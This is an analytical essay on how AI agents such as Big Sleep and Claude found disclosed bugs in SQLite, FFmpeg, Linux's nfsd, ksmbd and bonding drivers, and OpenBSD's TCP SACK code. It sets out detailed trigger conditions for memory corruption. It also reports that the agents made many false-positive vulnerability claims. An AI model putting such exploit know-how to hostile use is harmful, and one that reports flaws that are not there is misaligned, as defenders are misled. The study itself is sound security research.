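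C does not check array bounds. Each element of `aIdx` is four bytes, so a write to index −2 lands on the stack eight bytes before the array begins. In Google's test of a release build, this write replaced half of `pConstraint`, the pointer that the loop uses to step through the constraints, and the loop followed the damaged address on its next pass. Another compiler might put a different variable in that location.

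An explanation of the bug has three needed facts:

1. The comment on `iColumn`, in the definition of the constraint structure, gives −1 as the number for a row ID.
2. The planner puts row-ID constraints on the list like any others. `allocateIndexInfo` builds the list, and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne` has it passed to the virtual table.
3. `seriesBestIndex` subtracts 1 from whatever number it receives and uses the result as an array position.

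The explanation involves a single thread and does not depend on when memory is released. The planner's use of −1 is correct, and so is the subtraction for `start`, `stop` and `step`. The error occurs only when the subtraction is applied to −1. A later bug in the video library FFmpeg also involves a sentinel value.

The code extracts that Google printed come to only 29 lines (counted from the report), and a reader who has them needs only the second fact to complete the explanation. Collecting those lines automatically would be harder than one might expect for so few lines, because the planner reaches `seriesBestIndex` through a pointer that the virtual table registered earlier. A tool that follows function names down from the planner could miss that function.

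### From the commit to the crash

Google's excerpts come from one successful run. The run started from a commit that made a large change to how the planner handles conditions shared between the branches of an OR in queries on virtual tables. The agent summarized the change and guessed that a mistake would most likely involve "incorrect handling of WHERE clause constraints" in `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`. It read `allocateIndexInfo` first.

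This was a good place to look, because those two functions prepare and deliver the list that `seriesBestIndex` mishandles. But the agent suspected the planner, which was working correctly. The agent's hypothesis didn't mention −1, the row ID or `generate_series`.

After several steps that the excerpts leave out, the agent tried a modified version of a test that came with the commit. The test stopped with an error because it needed an add-on module that Google's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent realized it could use a different virtual table instead and searched the source for ones built into the program. It found several in the file `shell.c` and picked `generate_series` "for now as a starting point". It planned to write a query that "might trigger incorrect constraint handling", which was hardly more specific than its first guess.

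A query of this kind then crashed the program inside `seriesBestIndex`. The most important gap in the excerpts is that they omit the first query that caused the crash and the agent's reasons for writing it. By the arithmetic above, the query must have constrained the row ID, and the agent may have chosen the row ID because it already suspected the −1. But Google's researchers, who had the full transcript, describe the agent as "quite vague" about what it was trying to trigger at this stage, so a lucky choice seems more likely.

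After the crash, the agent identifies `iColumn` as the relevant field, lists the table's columns with their numbers, and states that constraints on the row ID use −1. From this it predicts that a row-ID constraint will make the assertion fail. It runs a query to check and reports that `iCol` is −2.

The agent's explanation has a small mistake. It gives `step` as column 2 and `stop` as column 3, while a comment in the code has them the other way round. Both numbers pass the assertion, so the conclusion is unaffected. The agent's closing summary ends at the failed assertion. Google's commentary, not the agent's quoted text, explains the write outside the array that makes the bug a security problem.

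### How much the agent knew before the crash

The published text from before the crash contains none of the three needed facts. By then the agent had found the right area of the code and a way to exercise it, and had recovered sensibly from a failed test. The cross-function reasoning, which connects the planner's −1 with the subtraction in `seriesBestIndex`, appears only after the crash.

By then the assertion had given the agent a great deal of help. An assertion is a check that developers add for a condition they believe is always true. Debug builds stop when the condition is false, while release builds usually leave the check out to save time. Google had deliberately given the agent a debug build. When the program stopped, the error message included the function's name, the line number and the developers' mistaken assumption, which was that `iCol` should lie between 0 and 2. The agent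 still had to work out how `iCol` could fall outside that range, and it did so correctly by combining information from two places in the code. This was cross-function reasoning, but on a much smaller problem than the one the agent began with.

A release build would have given Big Sleep less information. The damage would have shown up only when the loop next used the pointer, if at all, and the crash output would not have included `iCol`.

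The commit also helped by leading the agent straight to the planner's handling of constraints on virtual tables, and the bug concerns one of those constraints. An agent told only to find a bug somewhere in SQLite would have had far more code to consider. Google describes the bug as only loosely related to the commit, which is true in that the bug is not left over from that change.

SQLite is old, popular and open source, so Gemini had probably seen a lot of its code and documentation in training. Google's researchers noticed that the model often used `generate_series` in its tests without first looking up which virtual tables existed, although in other cases it did look. They remarked that it seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did and could therefore "cut some corners". It might also have learned the −1 convention in training, or it might have picked it up from the comment in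 the code, but the excerpts don't show which. A model working on an unfamiliar private codebase would have had to look up more of this information rather than guess.

The discovery is still genuine. As the team points out, human researchers also start with a vague suspicion, test it and end up with a slightly different bug. But although Big Sleep's transcript records many more steps than o3's report on the ksmbd logoff bug, it is weaker evidence of reasoning, because o3 had no crash to help it. The transcript is better evidence that an agent can choose useful experiments and interpret their results.

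Google published no hit rate for this bug. Its report refers to "this successful run" and describes what the model did in other cases, which suggests that there were several runs. The report doesn't give the number of runs, commits the team tried, or false positives.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

A short, one-line query reproduces the bug, and SQLite is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, so the team investigated why fuzzing had not found it.

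Fuzzing missed the bug largely because the fuzzers in regular use were not running the faulty code. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds its inputs to the code under test. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, used a harness built without `generate_series`. A second harness included an older version that did not yet contain the bug. There was a setup for fuzzing the program Big Sleep tested, but few people seemed to use it. The bug was also recent, so it had not survived years of fuzzing.

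Google then tried to find the bug with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, using the program that the agent had tested. The researchers checked that the starting examples included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. They also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary. AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if a starting example was already very close to the failing query.

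AFL's search method helps explain this. It changes its inputs at random and keeps the ones that make the program run new parts of its code. A constraint on the row ID runs the same lines of `seriesBestIndex` as a constraint on `start`, with only the number in `iCol` differing, so AFL gets no signal that it is getting closer. The agent could also deliberately write valid SQL about a chosen table, while most of AFL's random changes to a query produce text that SQLite rejects.

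The comparison is still a modest one, since 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, or an hour and a half on a hundred. Google published no comparable figure for the agent's computing use, and the agent also had a commit that pointed to the right area. The team acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to a text-based language like SQL. A fuzzer designed for SQLite could generate valid queries and systematically combine tables with conditions, including conditions on the row ID. The team thought such a target-specific fuzzer would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities as Big Sleep was in 2024.

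### CVE-2025-6965

In July 2025 Google credited Big Sleep with finding another SQLite bug. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that only attackers had known about the flaw and that Google had discovered it in time to prevent its use. There is little documentation of how it was found, although its cause is well documented.

The bug concerns aggregate queries, which combine many rows into one result, such as a total or a count. While preparing one, SQLite keeps a list of the columns the query mentions. The function `addAggInfoColumn` adds a column to the list and returns its position as a 32-bit number. Its caller, `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn`, stores the position in `iAgg`, a field with only 16 bits.

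A signed 16-bit number can't exceed 32,767. When SQLite stores a position from 32,768 to 65,535 in this format, the stored value is 65,536 too low, so 32,768 becomes −32,768 and 65,535 becomes −1.

Two other functions later use `iAgg` as a position in the list. According to Google's advisory, quoted on a security mailing list in Coopersmith's *SQLite* (2025), `sqlite3ExprCodeTarget` reads data from outside the list and may build a faulty instruction from that data. `agginfoPersistExprCb` also reads outside the list and can then write there. In the code printed in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN589* (2025), `agginfoPersistExprCb` checks that the position is below the number of columns, but every negative number passes. Only assertions guard against negative positions, so release builds have no protection against them, just as in the 2024 bug.

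SQLite's fix, as carried by the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, confirms this account. It makes SQLite reject any query with more aggregate terms than SQLite's column limit, which always fits in 16 bits. The conversion to 16 bits remains but can no longer change the number. The developers added the same check for aggregate functions such as sums, whose positions go into the same field, and widened three related fields to 32 bits. SQLite already had a column limit but didn't apply it to the list as a whole. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a query could therefore contain more aggregate terms than there were columns available.

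A correct explanation has to combine the position that `addAggInfoColumn` returns, its shortening in `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn`, and at least one later use. That takes three functions, or four to explain both the bad read and the bad write (counted from the code). Like the 2024 bug, this one doesn't involve threads or object lifetimes.

The functions that store and use the number are far apart. In the crash reports that CERT-Renater reproduces, both sit below a large function called `sqlite3Select`. `sqlite3ExprCodeTarget`, which uses the bad number, is three calls down, and `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn`, which creates it, is seven calls down, not counting repeated steps. Heelan's call depth of three was enough for the Kerberos bug, but here, starting from `sqlite3Select`, it would include `sqlite3ExprCodeTarget` and leave out `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn`.

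It is unclear whether Big Sleep made this connection by itself, because Google's staff had a lead. A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not immediately identify it. The group passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google declined to describe the indicators. They might have been as vague as the program's name or as specific as part of a malicious query. A specific lead would have made the task much closer to explaining a crash than to searching a codebase.

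Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to locate the vulnerability. This suggests that the agent compared versions, though Joyce doesn't say which versions or why.

Google's accounts also differ on who found the bug. Walker wrote that the agent "discovered" it. The CVE record, which Google filed, lists Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The record is probably worded more carefully. Google has published no prompt, transcript or number of runs for this bug, so outsiders can't tell which of the needed facts came from the agent and which from Stolyarov.

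Accounts of the danger differ as well. Walker called the flaw "critical", while Google's entry in the CVE record scores it 7.2 out of 10, one category below critical. SQLite's developers describe it only as a read off the end of an array and don't mention the write in `agginfoPersistExprCb`. They note that an attacker would first need a way to run arbitrary SQL, which few applications allow, and they complain that published reports about SQLite often exaggerate the harm. That general complaint doesn't rebut Google's specific claim that someone was preparing to use this flaw, but Google has not published its evidence for the claim.

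### A later finding that does involve object lifetimes

Disclosure records rarely name the functions involved, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) names them for a use-after-free that Big Sleep found in FFmpeg's decoder for the SANM animation format.

A SANM file can contain instructions to store a frame and fetch it again later. If the frame has an invalid size, `process_frame_obj` returns early, but with 0, the same value it returns after a success. Its caller, `decode_frame`, therefore stores the frame even though the decoder has not yet set the picture's dimensions. When the decoder reaches the instruction to fetch the frame, `process_ftch` adjusts the frame's position and calls `process_frame_obj` again. This time the decoder sets the dimensions and calls `init_buffers` to make room for the picture. That call can move the stored frame to new memory and release the old memory while the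 decoder is still reading from it.

The code reads data through an object called `gb`, which now holds a dangling pointer, like `start` in the nine-line example. After decoding, `process_ftch` restores the frame's original position, which writes four bytes to the released memory.

The explanation combines four functions and depends on the lifetime of the stored frame, so it is harder to follow than the explanation of either SQLite bug. The early return looks harmless unless the reader knows that the decoder will process the same frame twice. The record credits only Google Big Sleep with finding the bug, but it contains none of the agent's own words, so nobody outside Google can check whether the agent understood this sequence before FFmpeg crashed or worked it out from the crash report.

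## Kernel bugs that depend on several clients or threads

Anthropic keeps public records of bugs its Claude models have found. The entries from 2026 usually name the functions involved and link to the fix, but they seldom include anything the model wrote. Readers can work out from them what it takes to understand a bug, but not how the model came to understand it. Two of these bugs, both in servers inside the Linux kernel, each depend on more than one client or connection. Another kernel bug, which a university team found with Claude and a fuzzer, depends on two threads in a network driver.

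### A saved reply that outgrew its buffer

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, reported a buffer overflow he had found with Claude in nfsd, the Linux kernel's server for the Network File System (NFS). The bug affects version 4.0 of the protocol, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it as *CVE-2026-31402*.

A network sometimes loses a reply after the server has done the work. The client then repeats its request, which the server must not carry out twice. nfsd therefore keeps an object for each owner (the party on a client that opens or locks files) and saves the last reply there. If the same request arrives again, nfsd sends the saved reply.

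The copy goes into a 112-byte buffer. A comment in the header file `state.h` shows that the developers calculated this size by adding up the fields in a reply to OPEN, the request to open a file, which they took to be the longest reply. They were right in 2003, when nfsd did not yet save replies to lock requests.

When a client asks for a lock that conflicts with an existing one, nfsd refuses and includes the name of the existing lock's owner in its reply. The client that holds the lock chose that name, which can be up to 1,024 bytes long. The other fields take 32 bytes, so the longest refusal is 1,056 bytes. nfsd copies all of it into the 112-byte buffer and writes 944 bytes past the end. In simplified form, the function that does this is:

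```c
start = reply->length;
status = encoder(reply, ...);          // write the reply to this operation
if (owner) {
    len = reply->length - start;       // measure what was written
    copy(owner->saved, reply, len);    // no comparison with 112
}
```

The needed facts below come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8*, which includes Carlini's email to the kernel developers.

| Needed fact | Where it is in the code | If it were otherwise |
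|---|---|---|
| The buffer holds 112 bytes | `struct nfs4_replay`, in `state.h` | The refusal might fit |
| A refusal includes the name of the lock's owner | `nfsd4_encode_lock_denied` | Every refusal would take 32 bytes |
| The name can be up to 1,024 bytes long | A length check in `nfs4xdr.c` | A limit of 80 bytes would prevent the overflow |
| nfsd saves the reply without checking its length | `nfsd4_encode_operation` | nfsd would notice that the reply was too long |

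`nfsd4_encode_operation` handles replies to every kind of operation and calls the encoder for each through a variable, so a tool that follows function names could miss the connection, as with `seriesBestIndex` in SQLite. This function alone doesn't show how long the copy is, and `nfsd4_encode_lock_denied` looks correct when read alone. Carlini's email quotes fewer than 30 lines of code (counted from the report). It describes the function that writes the refusal but doesn't quote it.

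The bug needs a lock held by another client, but it doesn't need a race. The conflicting request can arrive at any time while the first client holds the lock. One thread writes the refusal and makes the bad copy. Carlini's crash report fits this, since the thread that wrote past the buffer had also allocated the object around it. A reader doesn't have to consider the order in which two threads run, but does have to follow data from one client's request into another client's reply, which the ksmbd Kerberos bug doesn't require.

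The overflow rarely, if ever, happens in ordinary use because it requires a name longer than about 80 bytes, and Jeff Layton, the kernel developer who fixed the bug, noted that most names are not very long. Clients would not notice an overflow, because nfsd sends them the correct reply and damages only its own memory.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) dates the bug to March 2003, but the change it reprints is dated 22 September 2003. That change created the buffer, and its author promised support for locks "soon!" The overflow became possible only when developers added that support without enlarging the buffer. Layton suspected this but didn't search the old history to confirm it. The bug was therefore at most about 22 and a half years old when Carlini reported it.

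Layton posted a fix two days after the report. Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] nfsd*, explains that a bigger buffer would have enlarged every owner's object to accommodate a few long names. His patch instead saves only the status code if the reply is longer than 112 bytes. He reasoned that the client had already received the full reply the first time.

But nfsd saves replies because some clients never receive the first one. After the fix, a client that repeated a refused request could get a status code with the rest of the reply missing. Chuck Lever corrected this in a follow-up patch that allocates a larger buffer when a reply needs one. As with Heelan's first Kerberos patch, knowing what caused the bug was not enough to fix it properly.

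### One file at a time

According to Lynch, Carlini's search method was very simple. A short script starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once for each file in the kernel's source code. In the prompt, Carlini presents the job as a capture-the-flag contest, a competition to find security flaws. He asks for the most serious vulnerability the agent can find and names that file as a hint. Changing the file each time keeps the agent from reporting the same bug repeatedly.

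The agent starts from the hint but can open any other file. If it started from `nfs4xdr.c`, it would have had the encoder, the refusal and the length check in one file, but would still have had to look up the buffer's size in `state.h` and the value of the name limit in another header. If it started from `state.h`, it would have had the buffer and the comment about OPEN, which is a strong clue. It would then have had to find the code that fills the buffer and work out which replies could be longer than OPEN's.

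Carlini has not published which file led to the bug or what else the agent opened, so the size of its context is unknown.

Heelan chose ksmbd and decided how much of its code to give o3, while Carlini chose only the kernel. The NFS bug is therefore better evidence that a model can find a bug that spans several functions without anyone first directing it to the right area.

The number of attempts is harder to interpret because several files could have led to the same bug, and the hit rate surely differed between them. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the hit rates for each starting file, the chance that at least one attempt reports the bug is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, assuming the attempts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the hit rate was 30% from `nfs4xdr.c`, 10% from `state.h` and 5% from each of two other files. The whole search would then find the bug about 43% of the time,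 although no single attempt had more than a 30% chance.

Because the prompt asks for the most serious vulnerability, an agent that noticed two bugs might report only one, so an agent that didn't report a bug may not have overlooked it. Presenting the task as a contest also implies that there is something to find, which may encourage false reports about files with no flaw. Heelan, by contrast, had told o3 to report nothing if it couldn't cite the code.

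Much of the human work was checking results after the search. Carlini said at a conference that he had several hundred kernel crashes he hadn't had time to check, and that he wouldn't send the developers reports he hadn't validated. It is unclear how many would turn out to be false. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* quotes Lynch's estimate of under 20%, but he based it on similar work of his own, not on Carlini's results. The article also quotes the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, who said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct.

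Carlini wrote the clear explanation in the NFS record. He told the developers that he had used a language model to find the bug but had checked it and written the email himself. The only trace of what Claude wrote is a set of diagrams in Lynch's article, which Lynch says come from Claude's first bug report. They show the fields of the refusal, including another client's 1,024-byte name, adding up to 1,056 bytes. Claude had therefore connected one client's lock with the length of another client's reply. A version of the diagram in Carlini's email also compares the total with the 112-byte buffer, though he may have added that part. It is unclear whether Claude drew the diagrams before or after it had seen a crash.

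### Another ksmbd bug at logoff

In March 2026 Carlini reported a use-after-free in ksmbd that closely resembles the logoff bug o3 had found the year before. In *ANT-2026-14WRNADB*, Anthropic credits its model Claude Mythos Preview. Lynch attributes this bug and the other four Linux bugs he links to Carlini to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's record is the better source, since the company should know which model it used.

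In SMB, a tree connection is a session's link to one shared folder. ksmbd keeps the folder's settings in a separate object, `share_conf`. A request has a pointer to its tree connection in `work->tcon` and reaches the settings through `work->tcon->share_conf`. Both objects have reference counts. When ksmbd disconnects a folder, `__ksmbd_tree_conn_disconnect` does this:

```c
ksmbd_share_config_put(tree_conn->share_conf);   // give up the settings
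if (atomic_dec_and_test(&tree_conn->refcount))   // any users left?
    kfree(tree_conn);                            // if not, release it
```

The count on the tree connection keeps it in memory while a request is using it. But by then the function has already dropped its reference to the settings, and ksmbd frees them if no other tree connection is using them. A request that still holds the tree connection can then follow the connection's pointer to them into freed memory.

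Carlini's patch describes how this can happen at logoff when two connections share a session. The table compares the facts needed for this bug with those needed for the 2025 bug.

| Needed fact | Logoff bug, 2025 | `share_conf` bug, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two connections can share one session | The binding branch of `smb2_sess_setup` | The same |
| Logoff waits only for requests on its own connection | `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` | The same |
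| What a running request keeps in memory | The session, but not its user object | The tree connection, but not its settings |
| What logoff releases too early | The user object, in `smb2_session_logoff` | The settings, in `__ksmbd_tree_conn_disconnect` |
| Where another request uses it | `smb2_sess_setup` and others | Handlers that read `work->tcon->share_conf` |

In both cases, a reference count protects an outer object but not something inside it. The 2026 code looks safer because `share_conf` also has a count, and the only error is the order of two steps. The release is also further from the logoff handler, two calls down (counted from the code).

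Carlini's fix moves the release of the settings inside the test, so ksmbd releases them only when the last user has finished with the tree connection. It makes the same change in `ksmbd_tree_connect_put`, which ksmbd calls when a request no longer needs the tree connection.

The bug may not need a shared session. In the patch that first gave tree connections a reference count, Jeon described a write request still using `work->tcon->share_conf` while another thread disconnected the folder. That race doesn't involve a logoff or a second connection, and the code of early 2026 doesn't appear to prevent it. A model could have noticed the faulty order first and then found logoff as one way to reach it. That would require fewer facts than o3 needed for the 2025 bug, although Carlini's description includes all five facts.

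### What the earlier repair left in place

After Heelan's fix for the 2025 bug, logoff still waited for only one connection, so anything else it released needed its own protection.

Tree connections once had two protections. In 2023, researchers reported through Trend Micro that logoff could release a tree connection while another connection's request was using it. Jeon then made logoff wait for requests on every connection bound to the session. openEuler's *[PATCH OLK-5.10 0/3] Fix 4 CVE of ksmbd* links this repair to CVE-2023-32256 and CVE-2023-32258. The patch that introduced the reference count also made the function that disconnects a folder wait until the last request had finished with the tree connection.

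Jeon later removed both waits. The one at logoff was gone by the time o3 read the code. The one in the disconnect function was still there when Heelan made his repair, so `share_conf` was probably safe at that point. But this wait had its own bug, because the last request lowered the count and then accessed the tree connection again to wake the waiting thread, which might already have released the connection.

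Jeon solved that problem by removing the wait and letting whichever thread finished last release the tree connection. This was correct for the tree connection, but the function still released the settings before checking the count. That order had been harmless while the function waited for the other threads to finish, and became a bug once it stopped waiting. In his patch, Carlini names this change as the origin of the bug.

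The `share_conf` bug did not exist yet at the time of the 2025 repair, so missing it was not an oversight. If Heelan had restored the wait for every connection, he would have closed the route through logoff in advance, but probably not the simpler race between a write and a disconnect.

Earlier publicity could have helped Claude Mythos Preview. Heelan's post about the 2025 bug had been public since May of that year, and Jeon's patches were public too. The model may have learned from these in training, or looked up the patches in the kernel's change history if it had access. Anthropic hasn't published a transcript that would show whether it did either.

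Publicity could have given the model the shared session, the narrow wait and the general idea of looking for an unprotected object inside a protected one. The faulty order of release became a bug only after Heelan's post, so publicity could not have revealed it. The discovery was therefore new, but o3's is stronger evidence that a model can work out this type of bug without an earlier example.

### A race between sending packets and changing the cards

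The bonding driver in the Linux kernel makes several network cards work as one. In broadcast mode, it sends each packet through every card. It gives the original packet to the last card and copies to the others, to avoid making an extra copy. Once the driver has handed over the original, the kernel can release it at any time.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a race in the Linux bonding driver. The function `bond_xmit_broadcast` works through a list of network cards that it obtained at the start, but it decides which card is last by calling `bond_is_last_slave`, which checks the driver's current list. If another thread adds or removes a card meanwhile, the lists disagree, and the function can keep using the original packet after handing it over.

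The paper's example has two cards, A and B. B gets the original packet because it is last in the list. Another thread then adds C, and the loop moves on to C, which is now last, and hands over the same packet again. This could happen in older kernels, such as the Ubuntu version that Whisonant (2026), in *[SRU][J/N][PATCH 1/1] net*, repaired, because their loop follows the current list.

The example doesn't quite fit the newer code, where the loop would never reach C because C isn't on the list at the start. The removal of a list entry is a more likely cause there. If the list is A, B and C and another thread removes C, then B counts as last and gets the original packet. The loop still continues to C and tries to copy that packet, which the kernel may have released. The published crash report supports this explanation, because the kernel failed in `skb_clone`, which makes such copies. The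 fix covers both cases by taking the last position from the list that the loop is using.

The team describes a method in which Claude Opus 4.6 groups related functions, including ones that send packets and ones that change settings, and tells the fuzzer syzkaller to test them more often. Syzkaller produced the crash, and Claude then read the crash report, suggested a race as the cause and wrote a test program to check. Claude failed many times but finished within several hours without human help.

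Grouping those functions takes some understanding of which data they share. But Bajaj and colleagues don't report that the agent predicted this bug, or stated either of the facts it depends on, before the crash. The connection between the two lists came afterwards, as with Big Sleep's explanation of the SQLite bug.

The agent still had a harder job than Big Sleep at that stage. Big Sleep's error message contained the assumption that had failed. The published crash report for the bonding bug, which comes from a later test program, shows one thread allocating, releasing and reading the packet. It doesn't show the other thread, which changed the list of cards, so the agent had to infer that this thread existed.

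The bug had been in the kernel for more than four years, since an earlier fix to the same function. Like AFL with the SQLite bug, syzkaller has no feedback to show that it is getting close, because both threads run code it has already reached and only the timing is unusual. The team argues that the agent's guidance narrowed the search enough for syzkaller to trigger the race. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with an unguided syzkaller run of the same length.

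They also found much simpler kernel bugs. One overflow in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, comes from one reversed comparison in `recvmsg_x`, directly below a comment with the correct rule. The team calls it trivial to spot for someone looking at that code, though a fuzzer would have trouble reaching it.

### Which findings rest on a crash

Carlini's NFS report includes a crash caught by KASAN, the Linux kernel's sanitizer for memory errors. His test used a 256-byte owner name, and KASAN recorded a 288-byte write, which is the name plus 32 bytes of other fields. The crash therefore confirms both the overflow and the calculated size of the write.

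KASAN can miss a smaller version of the same error. In Carlini's test, the buffer was inside a 400-byte object, with 64 bytes of other data after it (calculated from the crash report). KASAN detects writes past the edges of an object but not writes from one field into another. A refusal up to 64 bytes too long would therefore have overwritten that data without triggering a report. An agent that tried a name that was slightly too long and saw no crash could have wrongly concluded that the code was safe.

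The bonding bug also has a KASAN crash. According to Anthropic's record, the `share_conf` race comes from static analysis, which examines code without running it, and is "not yet dynamically reproduced". The evidence for it is the argument from the code and Jeon's approval of the patch. Jeon knows ksmbd better than anyone, but he had also removed both waits that would have prevented the race.

A closely related bug, listed in the NVD as *CVE-2026-23428*, partly confirms this. SMB lets a client pack several commands into one message, and the bug occurs when one command disconnects a folder and a later one in the same message still uses it. KASAN detected `smb2_write` reading a `share_conf` that `__ksmbd_tree_conn_disconnect` had released. The early release can therefore free the settings, and a handler can go on to use them. The crash involved only one thread, so it doesn't test the timing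 at logoff, but the code gives little reason to doubt that part.

Anthropic's label may not mean that a bug was never reproduced. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* (2026), on another ksmbd bug, has the same wording about static analysis and no reproduction, but its summary cites a KASAN report and a proof of concept that Anthropic sent to the kernel developers. The label may describe only what Anthropic had on file when it compiled the record. It is probably accurate for the `share_conf` bug, since that record mentions no crash or test program.

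Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which lets outsiders check that the record hasn't changed since. For the `share_conf` bug, the fingerprint covers little more than a date, a severity rating and the misspelt title "ksbmd one", and the fields for a description and technical details are empty. Anthropic also made this fingerprint in May 2026, after the fix was public, so it can't show what Claude had worked out when it found the bug.

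A finding based only on reading code deserves more doubt if the model is often wrong. Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the vulnerabilities their agents suggested in Windows drivers were false positives. In one device's firmware, an agent reported blank encryption keys as a Bluetooth flaw. When the researchers had the agent check the device's traffic, it found that the traffic wasn't encrypted and that the firmware never activated the reported code.

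Even a vulnerability report with a working test can be wrong. The team's agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a demonstration for each one, but many were false positives. Some demonstrations worked only in the agents' own test setup. In one case, the agent reported that one user could see another's data, but the application was meant to give both users access to it.

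## Bugs where a number changes meaning between functions

Two other bugs that Anthropic published in April 2026 each involve a single thread and can be explained mostly with arithmetic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in FFmpeg, the video library in which Big Sleep had found a use-after-free. In both cases, the program compares two numbers, and the comparison goes wrong only when one of them takes a value the developers did not expect.

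### How OpenBSD keeps track of missing data

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers every byte that a computer sends. The receiver replies with an acknowledgement, the number of the next byte it needs. This number can't report bytes that arrived after a gap, so the sender may repeat data that the receiver already has. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, fixes this by letting the receiver add the start and end of ranges of later bytes that have arrived. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

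When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of holes, the ranges that the receiver seems to be missing. It is a linked list, in which each entry has a pointer to the next. The function `tcp_sack_option` reads the ranges in an incoming packet and goes through the holes, shrinking or deleting those that the new ranges fill. If a range shows a new gap beyond the data acknowledged so far, the function appends a hole to the list. In shortened form, the parts that matter are:

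```c
if (SEQ_GT(sack.end, tp->snd_max))
    continue;                   // ignore a range that ends too late

/* ... go through the holes, shrinking or deleting them ... */

/* Last hole is p (and it's not NULL). */
if (SEQ_LT(tp->rcv_lastsack, sack.start))
    p->next = temp;             // attach a new hole after the last one
```

Here `snd_max` marks the end of the data sent so far, and `rcv_lastsack` marks the end of the highest range acknowledged so far.

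First, the function checks the end of a range against the data sent but doesn't check whether the start is too early. This omission is usually harmless because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second fact is that `SEQ_GT` and `SEQ_LT`, which mean "greater than" and "less than" for TCP's byte numbers, work only while the two numbers are less than 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, apart. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and return to 0 after about 4.3 billion, so an ordinary comparison would fail whenever a connection passed that point. The definitions in OpenBSD's *tcp_seq.h* instead subtract one number from the other and check the sign of the result, which is why the 2³¹ limit applies.

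Third, if a range fills the only hole, the function deletes that hole and `p` becomes NULL. The append step still writes to `p->next` to attach a new hole, which crashes the kernel.

The developers had reason to think this could never happen, because no number should satisfy both of the conditions it requires. A range has to start at or before the start of the hole to delete the hole, but it has to start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is beyond the hole, to reach the append step.

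### The contradiction in 8-bit numbers

An 8-bit number can take 256 values, which run from 0 to 255 if it is unsigned and from −128 to 127 if it is signed. A signed result outside that range shifts by 256, so 140 becomes −116 and −130 becomes 126.

OpenBSD's comparison method would also handle wrapping correctly here. To compare 5 with 250, it would calculate 5 − 250 = −245, which wraps to 11, so it would treat 5 as 11 places after 250. This is correct if the count has just passed 255. The method fails when the two numbers are 128 or more places apart.

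Suppose OpenBSD has sent bytes 10 to 39 and the other side has acknowledged only bytes 20 to 29, which leaves one hole at bytes 10 to 19. The code stores the end of a range as the number after its last byte, so the hole is stored as 10 to 20, the highest acknowledged range ends at 30, and the data sent ends at 40. A packet then arrives with a range that starts at 150 and ends at 20.

| Question | Subtraction | Answer |
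|---|---|---|
| Does the range end after it starts? | 20 − 150 = −130, which becomes 126 | Yes, so the range looks valid |
| Does it end within the data sent? | 20 − 40 = −20 | Yes, so the function accepts it |
| Does it start at or before the hole's start? | 150 − 10 = 140, which becomes −116 | Yes |
| Does it reach the hole's end? | 20 − 20 = 0 | Yes, so the function deletes the hole |
| Does it start after the highest acknowledged byte? | 30 − 150 = −120 | Yes, so the function tries to append a hole |

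The number 150 is 140 places after the start of the hole, which is too far for the comparison to work, but 120 places after 30, which is just close enough. Carlini and colleagues write that the subtraction overflows in both comparisons, but the contradiction occurs only if exactly one of them gives the wrong answer. If both did, 150 would count as before the hole and before 30, and the function would never reach the append step.

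With an end of 20, ten of the 256 possible starts have this effect, from 149 to 158. The range of such starts is just as narrow in 32 bits, where their number equals the number of bytes between the end of the range and the end of the highest acknowledged range. If that distance were 65,536 bytes, a randomly chosen start would have this effect one time in 65,536. A fuzzer would also need an open connection with a hole in its list.

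### Where the three facts are

Two of the three facts are inside `tcp_sack_option`, and the third is in the comparison macros. The function copies the start and end of each range straight from the packet, so a reader can see without checking its callers that the sender chooses both numbers.

A macro is named text that the compiler pastes in wherever the name appears, so it isn't a function. On a strict reading of the definition used here, the OpenBSD bug therefore needs no cross-function reasoning. A tool that collects code by following function calls might leave the macros out, but a model would probably know them anyway, because OpenBSD's copy has a Berkeley date of June 1993 and other systems use the same definitions. The comment above the macros explains that TCP numbers wrap but doesn't mention the limit of 2³¹, which a reader has to work out from the subtraction.

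In a copy from December 2000, the function is 220 lines long, and the test of the range's end is about 150 lines above the faulty write (counted from the code). Experts had read these lines and missed the bug, even though there are far fewer of them than the 3,300 Heelan counted for the ksmbd Kerberos bug.

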